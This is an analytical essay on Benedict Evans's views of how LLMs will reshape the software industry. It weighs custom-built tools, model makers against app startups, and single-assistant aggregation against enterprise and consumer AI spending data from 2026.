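Some programmers already distribute software this way. The writer Sloan describes a library of interface parts whose web page has a "copy prompt" button. Visitors pick some options and paste the resulting text into a conversation with an AI agent. Sloan thinks something like a postcard has replaced the old installer file. This also complicates the case for Dream Life. Digital Native presents it as good news that a founder could now build the app quickly, but a customer who can paste a prompt could build it just as quickly.

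Evans's earlier answer was that LLMs might be "the new SQL, not the new HAL9000". SQL is a language for getting information out of databases, and a vast amount of software uses it without users ever seeing it. HAL is the talking computer in the film *2001*. On this view, LLMs make it possible to automate far more tasks, but people still have to find each task and build for it. The argument was incomplete because it didn't explain why that work should stay with software companies.

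Evans gave an explanation in September 2026. Part of it is that a divorce lawyer never thinks about software. He adds that most of what companies have automated in recent decades was not obvious even to people who build tools for a living. The problem was often hidden inside some other process, and the right solution involved redefining it. Many successful software companies came after half a dozen others had tried and got it slightly wrong. Cheaper code would have saved the earlier companies some money, but they would still have built the wrong thing.

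An employee may have a good idea for handling supplier payments, but the process can involve 500 people in five departments, with several official record systems and sets of regulations. No one person can change it by asking a model for a tool. Once a task involves money and legal risk, the company also needs security, maintenance, an audit trail and someone to hold responsible. Evans's example is Carta, a $4 billion company that, as he puts it, "manages one spreadsheet for your CFO".

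The argument about agreement is the strongest of these, because 500 people still need to work in the same way even if the model is more capable. The argument about noticing is weaker because it assumes that a person has to bring the problem to the model. An agent with access to a firm's files and messages might well notice that someone copies the same figures every Friday. The argument about maintenance is somewhere between the two. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports the programmer Steve Yegge's warning that any model will eventually build a system too big for it to understand. Anthropic's Fable 5 had built such a system for Yegge and struggled with it for a week, though its successor looked likely to cope. A tool the size of a spreadsheet may never have this problem.

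A shared tool needs an owner, but the owner could be the company's own technical staff, working with a model, rather than a software startup. Evans lists building in-house among the options. His argument is a case against everyone improvising a private tool for shared work, and much less a case against companies making more of their own software.

### Hiring graduates

Evans's best illustration is recruitment. The accounting firm PwC hires three to four thousand graduates a year and manages this with dedicated software. Evans calls the process "institutionalized", meaning that people have worked out the correct way to do it and everyone must follow it. A small firm that hires five or ten graduates improvises with email, a shared folder and Google Sheets. If the firm grows, this will stop working, and it may move to a flexible product such as Notion or to personnel software for smaller businesses.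 But even inside PwC, a small team may track its own candidates in Google Sheets because Workday, the official system, is too rigid.

Evans concludes that AI "creates new choices and moves the thresholds". The small firm might stay with Google Sheets much longer, because a model makes the spreadsheet easier to manage at scale. It might ask Claude to build something, or find a new product that handles the hiring and also solves a problem the firm hadn't thought about.

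This concedes a lot, because if the threshold for buying software moves from ten graduates a year to a hundred, many small firms will never become customers. Evans doesn't estimate how far it will move, which a startup selling hiring software would want to know first. He also describes the chatbot as "a new freeform space that sits next to Excel and email". It takes some tasks from Excel, email and specialized applications, and loses others to specialized applications. In 2023 he had compared ChatGPT to a machine that didn't have its software yet. In this essay he treats it as one of the places where people improvise, and nothing in the essay suggests that he expects it to go away.

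### More code, few more users

If writing software was what held people back, AI tools that make coding easier should have led to many more useful programs. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this increase among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many people in a current comparison group would also be using AI without the researchers knowing.

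Developers using every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, saved 180% more sets of changes to their code. They worked on only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, which are finished versions packaged for others to use. The researchers attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and deciding what is ready. They also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply at Apple, but total use of new apps in their first three months, which the researchers judged from downloads or ratings, had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

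This fits Evans's view that writing the code was never the hardest part. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer told Eastwood that AI tools can clear a bottleneck if the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Evans says something similar about supplier payments. The flat downloads are harder to interpret. The new apps may be bad, or people may need time to discover them, and the researchers could not tell which. It is also possible that people who can get a tool from a model have less reason to download one, which would favor Evans's opponents.

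The study can't settle that, because it leaves out software that companies use only internally and its subjects were developers, whom Evans describes as unlike everyone else. The subjects closest to amateurs were the least active quarter of the developers who took up agents that work alongside them. Their saved changes rose by 217%, against 62% for the most active quarter. But they started from 0.4 a week, so they added less than one a week, while the most active quarter added about 13. If the small firm asked Claude for a program to track its ten graduates and kept it on an office computer, the program would not appear in these figures.

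## What follows for startups, incumbents and model makers

### Renting the model

Evans says little about business in the 2023 essay, but he does ask how thin the specialized products that people were dismissing as "thin ChatGPT wrappers" really are. He concedes that a product that is only an API call with an interface probably has little protection from competitors, since anyone can send similar prompts to the same model. But every technology company builds on something. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, uses Google Cloud for storage, yet people don't call it a thin wrapper around Google Cloud.

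His longer example is a legal software company during the previous wave of machine learning. It might have rented translation from Google and sentiment analysis, which judges the tone of a text, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Around these it built a product for law firms, with a sales force, an understanding of what lawyers needed, and perhaps some of its own models trained on its own data. It "didn't worry at all about competition from AWS".

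AWS rented out general capabilities and left legal software to others, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might well want to sell to lawyers directly. Evans saw this possibility and left open whether a few large, expensive models would "reach much further up the stack" than the earlier ones had. Single-purpose interfaces may well appear either way, as he expected, but a founder will care a great deal whether the startup or its supplier owns the interface.

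### From a question to a thesis

Evans wrote in 2024 that when a new technology arrives, incumbents usually try to make it a feature, as Google and Microsoft were then doing across their products. Some startups use it to take individual uses away from the incumbents, and others look for products that could not have existed before. On smartphones, for example, the photo site Flickr offered an app, then Instagram built a product around the phone's camera, and later Snap and TikTok used the touch screen, video and location. Evans hardly mentions model makers in this account.

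By February 2026 the model makers were Evans's main subject. He counted about half a dozen organizations with leading models of roughly equal ability, which overtook one another every few weeks. None had a network effect, unlike Windows. Nearly everyone used Windows, so developers wrote their programs for it, and those programs gave people another reason to buy it. By contrast, someone using an app built on an LLM doesn't know or care which company's model it uses.

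Evans also applied the old insult "thin wrapper" to OpenAI's own ChatGPT app. Like a web browser, the app is a box for input and a box for output, and OpenAI can do little to distinguish it from its rivals. Microsoft won the first browser war, but the win didn't matter because other companies built the websites people cared about. Even a monopoly lower in the technology stack may not help. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, but nobody builds "TSMC apps", and the company has little power over the products that run on its chips.

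Evans summarized the argument on one slide of his May 2026 presentation *AI eats the world*, under the heading "A provisional thesis". He argues that chat is a "terrible" user experience, so general use needs apps, and the model makers can't build or generate all of them. Because models are commodities with no network effects, he argues, they will become infrastructure and innovation will move up the stack. Elsewhere he quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who expects OpenAI to sell metered intelligence as "a utility like electricity or water". Altman presumably meant this as an ambition, but Evans follows the quote with the example of mobile networks, a trillion-dollar industry in which other companies built all the uses and kept the value.

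OpenAI surely can't build every specialized product, as "Unbundling AI" argues, but this is a weak step in the argument because OpenAI doesn't need to. If a few uses account for most of the money, a model maker can build products for those and leave the rest to startups. Most new products would still come from startups, as the essay predicts, but it would be wrong about who profits.

Evans attached a warning to the slide that these might be the wrong answers, but he hoped they were the right questions. According to his *Presentations*, he gave his next presentation, *AI Questions*, at the Slush conference in Helsinki in November 2026, after four in a row called *AI eats the world*. The new title fits the warning but isn't by itself evidence that he has dropped the thesis.

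### One assistant for everything

The analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation*, expects nearly the reverse. He calls agents "the ultimate Aggregators", using "aggregator" to mean a company that people go to first, so that suppliers have to reach customers through it, as websites do through Google. He thinks people will message an agent, which will use the computer for them, and he calls the interface designed once for everyone already "dead". Reece (2026) quotes a later passage in which Thompson explains that "no one wants to use apps because they are apps". People want to get something done or be entertained, and he expects using an app to seem odd once they can do that directly.

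Thompson has 689 apps on his phone and rarely opens most of them. He has also set up several agents for himself, including one that tracks his ideas and another for his company, which makes him the kind of tool builder Evans considers unusual. But Thompson's argument doesn't depend on everyone building their own agents, because a ready-made assistant takes much less effort to use than an empty text box with a coding tool behind it.

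OpenAI has wanted something similar. In Evans's account, a user might tell an agent to look at a recipe on Instagram and order the ingredients from the grocery service Instacart, using a ChatGPT account to link the two. If every service had to connect through that account, OpenAI would finally have a network effect.

Evans doubts that one simple, standard interface can stand in for many complex products, a recurring belief he calls the "widget fallacy". A demonstration looks good, but real use soon runs into an exception that needs the product's own screens and a human decision. The companies behind the products also have reasons to resist, since "no-one wants to be someone else's dumb API call". Evans notes that Instacart makes all its profit from showing ads, which an agent doing the shopping would presumably not look at. If connecting products to a chatbot does work, a developer can support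 both OpenAI's standard and Google's with much less code than separate iPhone and Android apps require. The user would then get a general assistant, but its maker could not lock developers in.

Companies are already split on whether to let AI agents use their services. Meta launched an agent called Muse on 9 September 2026, and Amazon cut off its access in less than two weeks, according to Zhao, in *a16z深度报告*, a Chinese account of research by Evans's former employer, Andreessen Horowitz. But Shopify, OpenTable, Expedia, Ticketmaster and Instacart, which Evans had used as an example of a company with reason to refuse, signed official integrations. Amazon can turn an agent away because shoppers already go straight to its site. Smaller services may need the customers more than they need control, and an official integration may leave them some say in what the user sees.

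OpenAI has tried to bring other companies' services into ChatGPT since it launched plug-ins in 2023. By March 2026, ChatGPT offered more than 85 apps, including ones for travel, shopping, food and health, The Decoder reported. This shows that developers are willing to take part, but attracting users is harder, and the number of apps doesn't show whether people book holidays this way. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Agents at the App Store Gates*, writes that OpenAI has built most of an app store, but Apple and Google still own the operating systems and the payment systems.

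Some of the most promising startups were moving away from mobile apps in 2026, even as new releases on Apple's App Store surged, according to The Straits Times' *AI is killing the app economy and building its successor* (2026). Instinct, a startup that sells a personal assistant, found its first large audience in August through Apple's iMessage. The assistant reportedly handles purchases at a rate of more than $1 billion a year, half of them travel, though Zhao also cites a study of early users' group chats in which they mostly discussed coding and technical automation. So even if Thompson is right that one assistant will replace many apps, a startup could build it. If Evans's main concern is whether model makers will capture the value, he doesn't need to rule out a single assistant so firmly.

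### Where businesses spend

The best evidence on who is capturing AI spending comes from investors. In *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on deploying generative AI reached $177 billion by September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier. Menlo has a large stake in the answer because it invests in Anthropic, whose stock market listing it celebrates at the top of the same page. Its breakdown of the spending is more useful than its total, which depends heavily on what one counts. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* lists 2025 estimates ranging from $37 billion, Menlo's earlier figure for American companies, to $1.478 trillion, Gartner's forecast for all AI spending worldwide.

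Of the $177 billion, $77.3 billion went on applications. Coding tools took $34 billion of that and chatbots $25 billion, which leaves about $18 billion for everything else. So businesses spent more on chatbots than on all specialized applications outside coding. This is some evidence against the view that chat is a terrible product, although a company can buy a chatbot for every employee without knowing how many will use it. Chatbots in late 2026 can also produce files and run agents, which the one Evans criticized in 2023 mostly could not. Still, if businesses wanted narrow tools instead, the $18 billion would probably be much larger by now.

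Coding looks at first like the best example for Evans's argument, because programmers do much of their coding in products made for it instead of in a general chat window. Coding is also the first category in a chart of business AI spending in his May presentation. He jokes that ChatGPT would draw that chart if asked for one showing product-market fit, meaning evidence that people really want a product.

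But the model makers sell most of these tools. Their coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, by Menlo's figures. All other coding tools grew 2.9 times to $10 billion, which implies about $3.4 billion the year before. The model makers' share of the market rose from less than a quarter to about 70%. Menlo also reports that "AI-native" companies hold 96% of coding. If that figure covers the whole $34 billion, most of the AI-native share belongs to the model makers, which also supply the startups.

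Coding counts against the firmer 2026 thesis that general models would be mere infrastructure. It supports the more modest 2023 forecast that the models would reach people through interfaces for particular jobs, but only partly. A coding agent takes written requests and can use a computer in many ways, so it is more like a general assistant whose first customers were programmers than specialized software like QuickBooks.

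Coding may be a special case. Model makers employ many programmers, so they understand these customers as well as any startup does, and programs can be tested. They know much less about running a hospital's billing department. Evans makes a similar argument about "Claude for X", his name for versions of Claude aimed at particular kinds of work. He compares them to the templates in Excel and calls them "helpful, but not the answer", because each of those templates still became a company. Model makers are testing whether they can succeed in other fields. By Zhao's account, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launched 127 products in six months, including Claude Design and Claude Science from Anthropic and tools for health, personal finance and job hunting from OpenAI.

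The startup that best fits the wrapper argument is Cursor, which sells a program for writing code and lets its customers choose among several companies' models. It reached $200 million in revenue before it hired a single salesperson for large companies, Menlo Ventures recounts, so it did without one of the things that protected the legal software firm in Evans's example. It also buys from companies that compete with it, which that firm never had to do. The $10 billion that coding tools earn outside the model makers shows that this is survivable, at least while the whole market is growing so fast. Lawyers' software has gone the way Evans described more closely. Harvey and Legora, which sell to law firms, have both rebuilt how their products review contracts to take advantage of agents. (Legora is another of Menlo's investments.)

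Incumbents have done better than the word "unbundling" suggests. They hold 91% of AI spending on IT, 88% in data science and 68% in human resources, and Menlo says they gained share in all three over the year. Evans's 2024 account allows for this, with incumbents first adding AI as a feature and startups later taking over particular uses. Startups may do so slowly, or not at all, where a company's records are already in the incumbent's system.

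Early in 2026, investors sold software shares because they worried that AI would replace traditional software. The sell-off became known as the "SaaSpocalypse", after SaaS, or software as a service, the usual name for programs that companies rent over the internet. Menlo answers that new budgets funded 55% of the growth in AI spending. The other 45%, about $65 billion, came out of existing budgets for software or labor. Menlo doesn't say how much came from each, and its conclusion that AI is growing the software market, "not eating it", would be weaker if most of that money had come from software. Evans gives investors a better argument. The earlier move to rented software left companies with far more programs than before, but it still killed many incumbents that couldn't make the change.

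The spending figures count most against Evans's claim that models are commodities. In 2025, *Is AI Really Eating the World?* argued that Evans had been too cautious, and that the evidence already pointed to models being interchangeable and applications capturing the value. Since then, the leading model makers' share of business AI spending has risen from 50% to 69%. Anthropic's share of what businesses spend on API access rose from 40% to 55%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, account for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. If customers thought the models were interchangeable, more of them would presumably have moved to the cheaper ones.

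Evans answers this by pointing to a shortage of computing capacity. While demand far exceeds supply, model makers can charge according to what the work is worth to the customer. He compares this to mobile networks in 2010, when smartphones had overloaded them, and considers lasting pricing power unlikely. That could well be right, but it makes the commodity claim a forecast about what happens after the shortage, so nobody can check it against prices in 2026.

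### What consumers pay for

Consumers have so far left more room for specialized products. Moore's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (October 2026) ranked AI companies by Americans' card spending as well as by traffic. Moore works at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups. Of the 50 companies that earned the most, 29 appear on neither traffic list, according to Zhao, so a company can evidently make money from AI without a mass audience.

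Many of the successful companies are more than wrappers. Suno, which generates songs and came 7th by spending, and ElevenLabs, which generates voices and came 10th, both stand out for the models behind their products. Plaud, in 16th place, sells a device and a subscription. OpenEvidence serves doctors and, by one estimate, reaches 50 to 60% of those in the United States. It is closer to the legal software firm, since much of its appeal comes from its knowledge of one profession. It now earns part of its money from advertising.

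This is a narrow market, however. The top 10% of spenders account for about half of the spending, and they disproportionately buy coding, productivity and creative tools. Only 13% of people who pay for one AI product also pay for another. If ordinary consumers were collecting specialized AI tools the way they once collected apps, that figure should be higher. (They may be using such tools free, or as features of software they already had, and neither would show up as a second subscription.)

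Evans wrote in February that Claude had "close to zero consumer awareness" and that Anthropic had no consumer strategy. In January, ChatGPT had eight times as many paying subscribers in the United States as Claude, according to Andreessen Horowitz, but by the October ranking it had three times as many. Claude had also overtaken Google's Gemini earlier in the year, though the two were nearly level after Google moved some older customers onto its AI plan.

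Evans was less wrong than this suggests. In August, 4.5% of American consumers were paying for at least one of the three. If few of them paid for more than one, Claude's subscribers made up about 1% of consumers. ChatGPT had 14 times as many monthly users as Claude on mobile phones. But 7.3% of Claude's subscribers have chosen its most expensive plan, which starts at $100 a month, compared with 1.1% for the equivalent ChatGPT plan. A product can do very well from such subscribers even if most of the public has barely heard of it.

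The evidence for Evans's wider argument is mixed. He expected brand and distribution to decide the contest between chatbots that look alike. That may be true of free use, since Gemini is far ahead of Claude on phones. But among people who pay, Claude caught up with Gemini without a search engine or an operating system to promote it, which is hard to explain if customers can't tell the products apart. Claude's gains do suggest he was right that little protects an early lead. In July and August, Claude's daily use on desktop computers fell and more of its American subscribers left, while ChatGPT began growing faster again after OpenAI released new models and a product for office work.
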